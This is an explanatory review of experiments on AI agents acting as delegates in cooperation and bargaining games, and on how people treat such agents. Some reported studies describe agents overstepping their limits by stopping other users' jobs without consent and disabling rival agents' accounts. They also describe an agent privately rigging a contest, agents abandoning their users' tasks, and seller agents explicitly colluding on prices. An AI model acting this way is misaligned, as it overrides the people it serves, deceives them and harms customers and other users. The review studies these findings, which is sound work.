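| Through ready-made agents | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Through customised agents | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Three people with three agents | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Groups that delegated succeeded more often, but the experiment was too small to show that delegation was the reason. Six of the 27 groups in the first two rows failed, including four of the 12 that played in person. If delegation made no difference, the probability that exactly *k* of the six failures would be among those 12 groups is C(12, *k*) × C(15, 6 − *k*) / C(27, 6). The probability of four or more is about 22%. Adding the results in the other direction that are at least as unlikely as the observed one gives a p-value of about 0.36 (Fisher's exact test). Pooling both kinds of delegation (20 successes in 23 groups) lowers the p-value only to about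 0.20. An experiment would need about 70 groups of each kind, or more than 800 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 67% and 87%.

The groups that played in person also came from a separate experiment, so chance did not decide who played and who delegated.

Among the 48 people who customised an agent, about 41% made it compensate, paying more when others had paid little. About 31% had it pay 2 units every round, 10% made it reciprocate, and 8% had it pay nothing. Few people, then, chose in advance to respond to low payments by paying less themselves. That fits the idea that delegation removes angry reactions, though Fernández Domingos and colleagues consider compensating mostly selfish, because a compensator lets others pay first and pays no more than the target requires.

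Payoffs also varied more among people who delegated. In an extreme case, a group could have three agents that always contribute 4 units a round and three that never contribute. The pool would reach 120 units in the last round and the group would succeed, but the contributing agents' principals would have nothing left, while the other three would keep 40 units each.

Most participants who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had customised their agents were more willing to delegate again. Groups that mixed people with agents copied from successful customised groups did no better than groups of people alone. In the mixed groups that failed, 12 of 15 people believed the humans had paid more, but the agents had paid slightly more.

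### Aiming at the target and missing it

In a larger online experiment in 2025 with 115 groups of four, Terrucha and colleagues found that delegation can raise people's willingness to pay and still make their groups fail. Each player started with 40 coins, the group's target was 80, and a group that missed it had a 50% chance of losing everything. At that risk, paying 20 coins to keep the other 20 has the same average payoff as paying nothing and keeping 40 half the time. After ten rounds, the groups learned they would play a second game, and those who had delegated could reprogram their agents first.

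Players could pay either 0, 2 or 4 coins per round, or any whole number from 0 to 4. Each delegator set their agent's first payment and filled in a table of responses to the others' average payment in the previous round. They also chose the pool level at which the agent would switch to a second table.

People who delegated made a payment in more rounds than people who played in person, in both games and whether they had three or five choices per round. But a smaller share of the groups that delegated reached the target in the first game (42 of 71, compared with 37 of the 44 that played in person). The gap came mainly from the groups with five choices, where 91% of those that played in person succeeded in each game, compared with about half of those that delegated. With three choices, the success rates didn't differ significantly.

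Terrucha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of precision. With three choices, the delegating groups paid an average of 91.8 coins in the first game and 79.9 in the second, almost exactly the target of 80. But individual groups can miss the target even when the average meets it. If one group pays 100 coins and another pays 60, the average is 80, but the first has wasted 20 coins and the second has fallen short.

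People who play in person can adjust their payments during the game. If the pool holds 70 coins before the last round, four players who have each been paying 2 can see that they will finish 2 coins short, and one of them can pay 4 instead. An agent could do this only if its principal had foreseen the problem. The settings also did not include the round number, so an agent couldn't tell a pool of 70 coins with three rounds left from the same pool with one round left.

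The agents' payments were also hard to predict because they depended on one another. Only 16 of the 284 delegators gave their agent a completely fixed plan. The rest wrote rules that responded to other people's rules, without knowing what those were. During play, most agents settled into paying about the same amount every round, and many paid well above or below 2 coins. This made the final holdings within a group less equal than when people played for themselves. Many of those people paid more at the beginning and less towards the end, which few agents did.

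Delegation had a clearer advantage after a failure. Groups that played in person and failed in the first game tended to pay less in the second and fail again, although there were only seven such groups. Among delegating groups, failure in the first game didn't predict failure in the second, and members of failed groups increased their payments. They may have seen low payments as programming mistakes rather than insults, especially since they could see one another's settings between the games. A simpler explanation is that a group that aimed for 80 coins and paid 70 had an obvious error to fix.

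The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. The advantage of delegation in 2022 could easily be due to chance, and the 2025 experiment found no clear difference in success with the same three choices per round. The 2022 groups were larger and faced a 90% risk, which may have provoked stronger reactions to free riders and so given delegation more of these reactions to prevent.

Theoretical results are mixed too. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) models people who sometimes make mistakes. Someone who plays in person can err in any round, so with a 10% chance of error per round, they have about a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten rounds. Someone who picks a ready-made agent can err only once, by picking the wrong one, but that mistake affects the whole game. In the model, groups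 with ready-made agents succeeded more often than groups playing in person for error rates up to about 45%. For agents that people programmed themselves, the limit was about 16%.

In the model, in-person play mainly adds random slips. In the 2025 experiment, it also let players correct errors, which mattered more. A commercial delegate could combine the advantages of delegated and in-person play by following a principal's overall plan while recalculating each round what the group still needs.

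### Language models in the same game

Language models could do that calculation, but they don't always act on it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play the six-player game at eleven levels of risk, from 0% to 100%. The models played for themselves rather than for principals, so the results show what a delegate might do if its principal didn't tell it how to play.

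When the risk is below 50%, players who care only about their average payoff do best if nobody pays. At a 10% risk, each would keep 36 units on average by paying nothing, compared with 20 by meeting the target. The table shows the results when six copies of the same model played together. The best possible average payoff across all the risk levels was 25.5 units.

| Model | Average payment at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff |
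|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Four of the models paid even when the risk was zero. The standard prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and never gave the player a goal of its own, which might explain some of these payments. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own cash mattered, Haiku and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk, but they still paid about 20 units when the risk was 10%. Both models mostly answered correctly when asked separately which strategy earned more. A very cautious player might reasonably pay at 10% risk, so the payments at zero risk are stronger evidence that the models were following a habit.

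Reaching the target is also a poor measure of how well a group does. Grok's groups always reached it, but they kept paying long after the pool was full. Qwen's groups nearly always failed because their agents paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and then usually nothing in the tenth.

That habit could make a group fail even when the other agents were reliable. Five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. If the Gemini agents together contribute 100 units and the Qwen agent contributes 18, the pool is 2 units short. At a 90% risk of loss, each Gemini agent then keeps 2 units on average and the Qwen agent keeps 2.2, when all of them could have kept about 20. The Qwen agent causes the failure but still does better than its partners, as the lowest contributor in a group always does unless everyone is certain to lose everything.

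A customer who compares delegates only within one group could therefore choose the one that does the most damage. Huynh and colleagues simulated users who switch to whichever model earns more. When the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen became the most common model. At a 90% risk, such groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 whose members met in changing groups, Gemini did best at risks of 50% and 90%, because Qwen's users were also harmed by the failures it caused.

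### What one person's delegate does for the others

A delegate can also help people who didn't ask for one. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu and colleagues had 243 people play the chip-trading game in groups of three. Each group played three games in random order, one with access to an Advisor, one with a Coach and one with a Delegate. Players could use or ignore the help on each turn, and their partners couldn't tell which they did. The baseline came from an earlier study in which 72 groups without AI captured 53.7% of the largest possible gain.

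| Type of help | Players who would choose it again | Change in the group's share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 percentage points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |

When asked which kind of AI help they would choose, 21% of players chose none. Players most often wanted the Advisor, which barely changed the result, while groups gained most with access to the Delegate. The p-value for that gain was 0.033, but it rises to 0.10 after correcting for testing three kinds of help, so the evidence is only suggestive.

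The same model powered all three, so any real difference must come from how people used it. Advisor users changed 29% of its proposed offers, making the trade smaller more often than larger. Coach users revised only about 31% of their own offers after receiving its comments. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people filtered out good offers in favour of cautious, even-looking ones. Time pressure may have contributed, because players had 60 seconds per turn and the model took more than ten seconds to answer. This left less time to consider its advice but didn't matter to players who had delegated.

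The Delegate's effect is puzzlingly large, though. In simulations, groups made up only of these agents captured 59.5% of the possible gain, and people with access to the Delegate used it for just under half of their offers. A simple mixture of human and agent play would therefore capture about 56.5%, but the groups with access to the Delegate captured about 62%. Either the agents also improved other people's trades or the estimate is too high by chance.

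Some evidence suggests that delegates also benefit people who don't use them. In games with the Delegate, players who never used it for an offer gained 21.6% more than players in the baseline, and slightly more than the players who did use it. Zhu and colleagues describe the agents as cooperative market makers because their larger and better offers gave everyone more chances to trade.

But players decided for themselves whether to delegate, so those who declined may have been better traders. The gain to non-users also narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), even before correction. The Advisor games are another reason for doubt, because players who didn't use the Advisor gained nothing, even though the AI-assisted trades were about as numerous and valuable as those in the Delegate games. Requiring one randomly chosen player in each group to delegate would show much more clearly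 how delegation affects the other two.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

People who share a resource can each use a separate agent or all use the same one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these two arrangements in 77 simulated situations. In one, four researchers needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) from a shared budget of 100 million. Either each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could message one another, or a single coordinator served all four. Other situations involved a queue for software changes, a fully booked clinic and a shared order or booking.

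The table compares the results for two Claude models. The budget and queue figures are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
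| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 71% | 83% | 85% | 89% |

The separate agents failed in different ways. When they shared a computing budget, many did nothing, and inaction was more common in larger groups. Among Sonnet 5 agents, 66% took some action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

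Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same situation, because the total counts replacing a job with a more valuable one as an improvement, although the person whose job was replaced would probably disagree. The group outcome can therefore improve when delegates override one another's principals, and a single total does not show this.

With shared orders and bookings, the main problem was timing. One user in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The request nearly always went out to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases it hadn't arrived by the time that agent committed the group to the purchase. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The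 Opus 5 groups then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

Better instructions also helped. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day rather than move a routine appointment. Once their instructions required them to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers, their success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the original coordinator's 84%. The separate agents could already do the task but lacked a clear rule about whose needs came first. For the computing budget, an extra agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value had a similar effect in groups of four and eight.

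A coordinator sees every request and can weigh them against each other, advantages that real principals may not want to give it. In the bicycle sale, one agent for both sides would know both reservation prices and never miss a deal. But both sides would have a reason to lie to it and to worry about who built it. The users in these simulations wanted different things but could usually reach a compromise, so the results apply more to colleagues who share a budget than to a buyer and a seller.

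Instructions that leave no room for compromise can produce much worse behavior. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. With Mythos 5, a more capable model, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

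Some users lost out when the agents settled matters peacefully. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. The winning agent had privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

### When every delegate has the same idea

Delegates that run on the same model may also interfere with each other because they make similar choices. Anthropic reports that agents sharing a system with limited capacity all began to submit requests as fast as they could, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment.

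Small differences between agents can make them less likely to crowd the same destination. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose where to send a request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.12 when every agent in a group saw the same arbitrary number in its prompt, and rose to 7.25 when each saw a different number.

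The numbers contained no useful information. Agents chose the most popular option almost equally often under both arrangements (160 and 158 times out of 216). But agents in a group tended to make the same choice when they shared a number, and spread out their requests when they had different ones. Principals might provide some of this variety by writing different prompts, as hundreds of people did when Imas and colleagues had them instruct the same model to trade a car.

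### Cooperation at other people's expense

So far, cooperation among delegates has been good for the people involved, but for sellers in a market it can mean keeping prices high. Suppose three shops each buy a product for $10 and sell it to 90 customers, who all go to the cheapest shop. If all three charge $16, each sells 30 units and earns $180. A shop that cuts its price to $15 sells all 90 and earns $450, until the others follow. Competition should push the price down to just above $10. If the shops agree not to go below $16, customers pay $540 more in total than they would at cost.

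Anthropic put three to eight agents in a game of this kind, which economists call Bertrand competition. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and had the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

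They also matched each other's prices to the penny when they could communicate only through a public price list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but identical prices alone don't prove it, because competing sellers would also converge on one price, just above cost. Figures showing how far prices stayed above the wholesale price would make the evidence stronger. The explicit agreements in the private channel are much clearer evidence of collusion.

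Each of these agents did what a shop owner would want, without any owner having to ask for a cartel. The same methods that help delegates cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, such as contracts or programs that the other side can read, could also help sellers keep prices high. If researchers measured only how well the delegates did for their principals, they would count those high prices as a success, because the customers aren't players in the game.

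Similar models may find it especially easy to settle on a common price. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more in their behavior, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude. Banning private messages between sellers' agents would remove the clearest way to reach an agreement, but competing agents could still read the prices that shops have to show customers.

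## How people treat another person's delegate

Delegates often bargain with people rather than other delegates, as when a shop's software haggles with a customer. In many experiments, people cooperate less with machines than with other people, a tendency researchers call the machine penalty.

Much of the evidence comes from machines that don't represent anyone. A delegate's losses fall on the person it represents, so people may treat a delegate better than they treat those machines.

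### Who gets the machine's money?

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, checked the instructions of 160 earlier experiments. Only nine passed the machine's earnings on to a person, and 132 did not tell participants where the money went.

They then ran their own experiment with 1,198 Americans, about 900 of whom made decisions. Each decision-maker chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which was better for the decision-maker. The partner was either a person or a machine, and the researchers varied what happened to the machine's earnings.

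| Partner | Who received the partner's earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants weren't told | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine kept them | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

People were about 20 percentage points less generous to a machine that earned money for nobody than to a person. When another person received the machine's money, the gap was about 6 points. From people's choices, von Schenk and colleagues estimated that someone who was ahead would give up about 53p to give another person £1 more, about 31p if the £1 went to a person behind a machine, and almost nothing if nobody received it.

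Participants who weren't told where the money went were about as selfish as those who knew that the machine kept it. Afterwards, 42% of them said they thought nobody received it, compared with 18% of people who had only read the same instructions and had no money at stake. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that the participants believed what was convenient. A customer who haggles with a shop's chatbot could easily do the same and forget that the money goes to the shopkeeper.

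### Bargaining with an AI in Osaka

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), a University of Osaka discussion paper, tested whether a human beneficiary also matters when the machine can make counteroffers. Two players had up to three stages to divide 100 points. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. If the second player refused the final offer, both got nothing.

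Delay was expensive. Each extra stage multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4. If both players cared only about money, the first would open by offering 16 points:

- In the third stage, the first player could keep almost all 100 points, which would be worth 36 after two delays (100 × 0.6²).
- In the second stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60 points, also worth 36 to the first player. That would leave the second player with 40, worth 16 after one delay.
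- In the first stage, an offer of 16 points would be just enough for the second player to accept.

The 78 participants, all students, played ten rounds each. A third of them played against one another, and the rest played against GPT-5.4. For half of those who faced the AI, nobody was paid for its points. The other half were equally likely to be paid their own earnings or those of an AI agent that had played against someone else. What a participant left to the AI could therefore become another participant's pay. The researchers explained the payment rule but left participants to work out this consequence.

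| | Against a person | Against an AI with no beneficiary | Against an AI with a possible beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among people's 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Games settled in the first stage | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Games that ended in impasse | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

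People offered less to the AI than to other people, and their average offer was almost the same whether or not another participant might get the AI's points. But when another participant might get them, people refused far fewer low offers and settled sooner, at stage 1.10 on average compared with 1.22, counting an impasse as a fourth stage. People didn't settle significantly sooner with each other than with an AI that had no beneficiary.

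Fu and colleagues suggest that the first player's strong position kept offers from rising. A responder's decision is different, because a refusal directly destroys the other side's share.

The payment rule makes the result on refusals more convincing. Participants in the last group had only a 50% chance of being paid for their own result, so refusing an unfair offer cost them less on average than it cost the others, yet they refused less often. However, the comparison rests on 18 refusals in one group of 26 people and three in another, so a few stubborn participants could have strongly influenced it. The AI also opened with 40 points almost every time, so the experiment can't show whether people would accept much worse offers for a beneficiary's sake.

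### Delegates with a known principal

The Osaka participants had to infer that someone might benefit, whereas *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) made clear whom the AI represented. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five short games in pairs. ChatGPT could make one player's decisions, but that player still received the resulting payoff. The other player stated what they would do if the person decided and what they would do if ChatGPT decided.

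People cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 56% of the time when the other player decided in person and 49% of the time when ChatGPT decided for that player. With ChatGPT deciding, the share who trusted the other player with money fell from 74% to 62%, and offers in the ultimatum game fell by about 6%. In a 2016 experiment by de Melo and colleagues, people also offered fewer lottery tickets to other people's agents than to the people themselves.

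Some principals personalised their delegate by answering seven questions about their character, such as whether they cared more about fairness or efficiency. ChatGPT then decided as a person with those answers would. The other players knew this but treated the delegate no better.

In this design, each player answered for a person and for ChatGPT side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) avoided this problem by giving each player a fixed label. Its 2,234 participants divided 12 points in groups of three, and any two players could agree on a division and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", although every player was human.

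In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than the other players. Most of the gap arose because they got smaller shares of the deals they joined, and the rest because they were left out of deals more often. The gap showed no clear sign of shrinking over ten rounds with the same partners. Because people made all the decisions, the gap can't come from AI agents bargaining badly.

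Godazgar and colleagues told some participants that the AI players were independent agents and others that they were acting for people. The gap was 16.0p per round for independent agents and 14.8p for delegates. This difference could easily be due to chance, though telling participants that an AI acts for a person may still have a modest benefit.

This seems to conflict with the large effect of a beneficiary that von Schenk and colleagues found, but the difference may come from the tasks. Their participants divided money with a partner who could no longer respond, so the main reason to give was concern for whoever received the money. In a negotiation, an offer also depends on what people think the other side will accept, and learning that a delegate has a principal may not change that estimate. The Osaka results fit this explanation, since a possible beneficiary affected people's refusals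 but not their average offers.

### Fair agents that sometimes broke their promises

How an agent behaves can also affect the penalty. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China play a prisoner's dilemma, some with each other and some with agents running on GPT-4. Players earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator earned 10. In each of ten rounds, players met a new partner and exchanged two messages each before choosing.

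Each agent was selfish, cooperative or fair. Selfish agents bargained only for their own points, and cooperative agents aimed for a good result for both sides. Fair agents aimed for fairness but put their own interests somewhat ahead of their partner's.

Half the students knew whether their partners were people or "intelligent machines". The table compares their cooperation with each kind of agent to cooperation between people. The figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024).

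| Partner | Students' cooperation rate compared with human pairs |
|---|---|
| Fair agent | 3.8 percentage points lower (not significant) |
| Cooperative agent | 16.9 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 26.5 points lower |

The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, and many students took advantage of them. Defecting against such an agent gave a student 10 extra points and left the agent with 60 fewer. As the experiment is described, the agents did not represent anyone, so no person lost those 60 points. Students might have exploited the cooperative agents less if another student had lost money as a result.

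Fair agents broke some of their promises to cooperate. Experts who read the agents' reasoning attributed most of these broken promises to concerns about exploitation or an unequal result. Wang and colleagues found that students cooperated most with agents that broke promises occasionally, but this correlation doesn't show that breaking promises increases cooperation. Students may have been responding to the fair agents' readiness to defect against an unreliable partner, which an agent could show without making a false promise.

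The fair agents didn't remove every sign of the penalty, either. Students agreed to cooperate with them in 87.5% of rounds, more often than with other people, but also broke those agreements more often. Overall, they cooperated with the agents about as often as with people.

The students who knowingly played with fair agents were in Xi'an, while those in the other three groups in the table were in Kunming, so some of the fair agents' advantage could also reflect differences between the students. Among students who didn't know what their partners were, the human pairs and the fair-agent group were both in Xi'an, and their cooperation rates differed by only 2.2 points. This supports the claim that fair agents can match people, but it doesn't show that they can do so once people know they are machines.

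### Faces and emotions

Before language models, researchers tried to reduce the penalty by giving machines human features. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (De Melo and Terada, 2019), 945 people in the United States and Japan played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Some believed they were playing with another person and others with an autonomous machine, but all of them played with the same script, which defected first and then copied the participant's previous move.

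Each partner had a virtual face that looked typical of either the United States or Japan. When the face suggested a different culture from the participant's, people cooperated in 41% of rounds with supposed humans and 34% with machines. When it suggested the same culture, the two rates did not differ significantly.

The faces also showed emotions. A "cooperative" face looked joyful after both players cooperated and regretful after the partner exploited the participant. A "competitive" face looked joyful after the partner exploited the participant and regretful after both cooperated. With partners from another culture, participants cooperated in 45% of rounds if the face was cooperative, 39% if it was neutral and 29% if it was competitive. With a cooperative face, the difference between human and machine partners was no longer significant.

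Emotion therefore made a bigger difference than whether the partner was presented as human. The evidence on culture is weaker. De Melo and Terada analysed same-culture and different-culture pairs separately and found a significant gap between cooperation with humans and with machines in only one group, which doesn't prove that the gaps differ. They also note that, when faces were neutral, people tended to cooperate more with humans from another culture than with those from their own, perhaps to avoid seeming prejudiced. That would widen the gap without anyone treating machines worse.

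### Why people treat machines worse

People may feel less guilty about taking money from a machine. The best evidence comes from von Schenk and colleagues, whose participants stopped minding that they earned more than the machine when no person received its earnings. Guilt may also be weaker when two people interact through a machine, which would explain why participants gave less even when they knew someone would benefit.

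The expectation that machines won't retaliate can't fully explain the penalty, which also appeared in von Schenk's experiment, where the partner couldn't retaliate. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues studied a game in which nearly 2,000 people could contribute to a shared fund. Letting players punish each other increased cooperation with supposed machines, but the penalty disappeared only when players could both punish and reward each other. If people were selfish towards machines only because they expected no punishment, adding punishment should have removed the penalty, unless they doubted that machines would use it.

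De Melo and Terada think people treat machines as outsiders by default. The effect of a face from the participant's own culture fits this idea, but the effect of emotion could have another explanation. A partner that looks regretful after exploiting someone seems likely to cooperate next time, so cooperating with it may simply be sensible.

People may also be unsure what a machine will do. Dvorak and colleagues included a coordination game, in which the players do well by making the same choice. Neither gains at the other's expense, so guilt should hardly matter. Yet only 60% of people picked the most common option when ChatGPT decided for the other player, compared with 69% when a person did. The most likely reason is that they found ChatGPT harder to predict.

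Finally, people may doubt that anyone benefits from the machine's earnings. The beliefs of von Schenk's uninformed participants support this, but doubt can't easily explain the penalty in Dvorak's experiment, where the instructions made clear that a real participant would receive the payoff.

An experiment could separate these explanations better by telling people exactly which offers a delegate will accept and varying whether it has a principal. If people who were certain of the delegate's response still gave it less than they gave a person who accepted the same offers, guilt or a bias against outsiders would be the more likely cause.

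### What a principal can do about it

A principal whose delegate bargains with a person should expect somewhat worse offers. In the bicycle sale, where there is $60 to divide, a fall like the one in Osaka (3.5 points out of 100) would cost the principal about $2. Saving an hour of haggling may well be worth that, but the 18% gap in Godazgar's groups would matter more. That gap was nearly twice as large when most of the group were labelled human, so a lone delegate among people may do especially badly.

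Telling the other person who will bear the result probably helps. "I'm selling this bicycle for Maria, who will get the money" is easy to write and makes it harder to hold the convenient belief that nobody loses. The Osaka results suggest that this would make people more willing to accept the delegate's offers, but would not lead them to make better offers themselves. The principal may therefore do better if the delegate makes the first offer.

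The delegate also shouldn't give way unconditionally. Students exploited the agents that always cooperated, even though they rated those agents as more trustworthy than people. A delegate that offers a reasonable split and refuses a much worse one is more like the fair agents, although nobody has yet tested those agents acting on behalf of a principal.

Principals also have a reason to hide their delegates, since hiding them avoids the penalty. When Dvorak's participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards people. Principals delegated slightly more often when the other side couldn't tell whether they had (41% of decisions compared with 38%).

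## The argument that delegates will change norms of cooperation

A norm of cooperation is a shared expectation about how much to give, concede or refuse, which people keep up by reacting when someone breaks it. Proposers in the ultimatum game, for example, know that a responder may well refuse 20% of the money, and most offer a good deal more. If delegates take over a large share of bargaining, such expectations might change even among people who still bargain in person. The argument for this has three premises:

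1. Much exchange will pass through delegates.
2. In those dealings, the acts that keep norms alive become rarer or take a different form. These acts include refusing an unfair offer at a cost, remembering a cheat and feeling guilty.
3. What people meet in dealings with delegates changes what they expect and do elsewhere.

If all three are true, norms will shift, but we can't tell from the argument in which direction. People could learn that unfair offers work if delegates give in to them, or that they don't if delegates always refuse.

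The first premise is a forecast, and its importance depends on which dealings delegates take over. Shoppers in many countries pay the listed price and rarely haggle, so they would often lose little practice in treating others fairly if a delegate shopped for them. The premise matters more for pay, rent, second-hand goods and refund disputes, where people still learn from each other what counts as reasonable.

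### Refusals and guilt

Refusing a low offer costs the responder money, but anger or reputation may make it worthwhile. *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019) describes a model by Nowak, Page and Sigmund in which proposers can find out how a responder behaved in the past. Refusing $2 out of $10 costs the responder $2, but if the next five proposers hear about the refusal and each offer $4 instead of $2, the responder gains $10.

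Whether delegates make refusals rarer depends on the kind of delegate. People who programmed simple agents refused more low offers than people who answered on the spot, but many language models accept almost any deal that leaves them better off.

A delegate's refusal may also teach the other side less. A seller who hears a buyer call an offer insulting may feel embarrassed and do better next time. If two delegates fail to agree, the buyer still loses the deal, but the seller may learn only that there was no sale. The firm that supplies the seller's delegate might work out from thousands of failed negotiations what people consider fair and adjust the software, but its customers wouldn't learn this themselves.

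Guilt probably weakens too. People cheated more when a machine did the reporting for them, and they cared less about a partner's losses when the partner was a machine. But guilt might not be necessary with some delegates, since a developer can train a model to be fair or forbid it from telling particular lies.

### Reputation among delegates

Software ought to be good at remembering who has cheated. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models use such memories when they negotiate. Five agents played the parties to a building project, such as a company, a ministry and a local community. They negotiated over five issues with four options each, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail. The same five parties played 20 games in a row, each about a different project.

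After every game, each agent gave the others a trust score between 0 and 1. It carried only these scores, not the conversation, into the next game. The researchers compared three ways of scoring. In one, the agent used its own judgement. In another, it followed a fixed list of behaviors, such as how often a party cast the deciding vote against a deal. The third was an older method, the beta reputation system, in which the agent only counts good and bad acts and a formula turns the counts into a score. In its basic form, the score for a party with *g* good acts and *b* bad ones is (*g* + 1)/(*g* + *b* + 2). A stranger starts at 0.5, and a party with three good acts and one bad one scores 0.67.

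The agents were good at spotting the saboteur. By the fifth game in the main setting, they gave it the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and method. But knowing whom to distrust didn't reliably help them reach deals. The table shows how often negotiations succeeded in groups with one hard bargainer, three more accommodating parties and the saboteur. The agents' own scores in it come from the method that relied on their judgement.

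| What the agents had | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Random scores, with instructions on using them | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Their own scores, without instructions | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Their own scores, with instructions | 68.5% | 52.5% |

When agents had no instructions, trust scores produced no statistically significant improvement for either model under any method. Sarker and colleagues then gave instructed Grok agents the same scores that uninstructed ones had formed, and agreement rose by 25 percentage points on average. The uninstructed agents therefore had the information they needed but did not act on it. In groups with two hard bargainers, instructions helped Grok less and Gemini hardly at all.

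Every game contained a deal that all four honest parties could have accepted. Because the saboteur would vote against it, all four had to vote in favour, but often one of them held out for better terms or assumed the vote would fail anyway. In one final round, an agent rejected an acceptable deal because it expected another party to block it, but that party voted yes.

Two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, reached agreement in about 95% of games without trust scores when they reasoned step by step. That left little room for trust scores to help, so the researchers concentrated on the two models that struggled. The experiment also tests memory better than it tests punishment, because the saboteur wanted the talks to fail and refusing its proposals did it no harm.

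A reputation system can also damage a norm if it counts the wrong things. When Gemini scored the others from the fixed list, it ranked an honest party below the saboteur in about 10% of comparisons, and most of the low-trust proposers it faced were honest hard bargainers. A system that treats lone refusals as a bad sign can give a low score to someone who turns down unfair offers. If delegates carried such scores from deal to deal, people who enforce fairness by refusing those offers would lose business.

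Designers also have to decide how quickly a delegate forgives. In the beta reputation system, evidence lost 10% of its weight with each new game, so an act kept about 35% of its original weight after ten games. In the other two methods, evidence lost 30% each time, leaving about 3% after ten games. People differ on how long to hold a grudge, but a supplier could set one rate for all its customers.

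In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes tested whether cooperation lasts when new agents learn from earlier ones. Agents played a game in which the recipient of a gift gained more than the giver gave up. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and newcomers could draw on their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up with significantly more resources than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. When agents could also give up resources to punish others, only the Claude groups benefited. The ranking is out of date, but the newer models that Sarker and colleagues tested also differed in how well they used what they knew about each other. The second premise may therefore be true of only some delegates.

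### Do habits carry over from machines to people?

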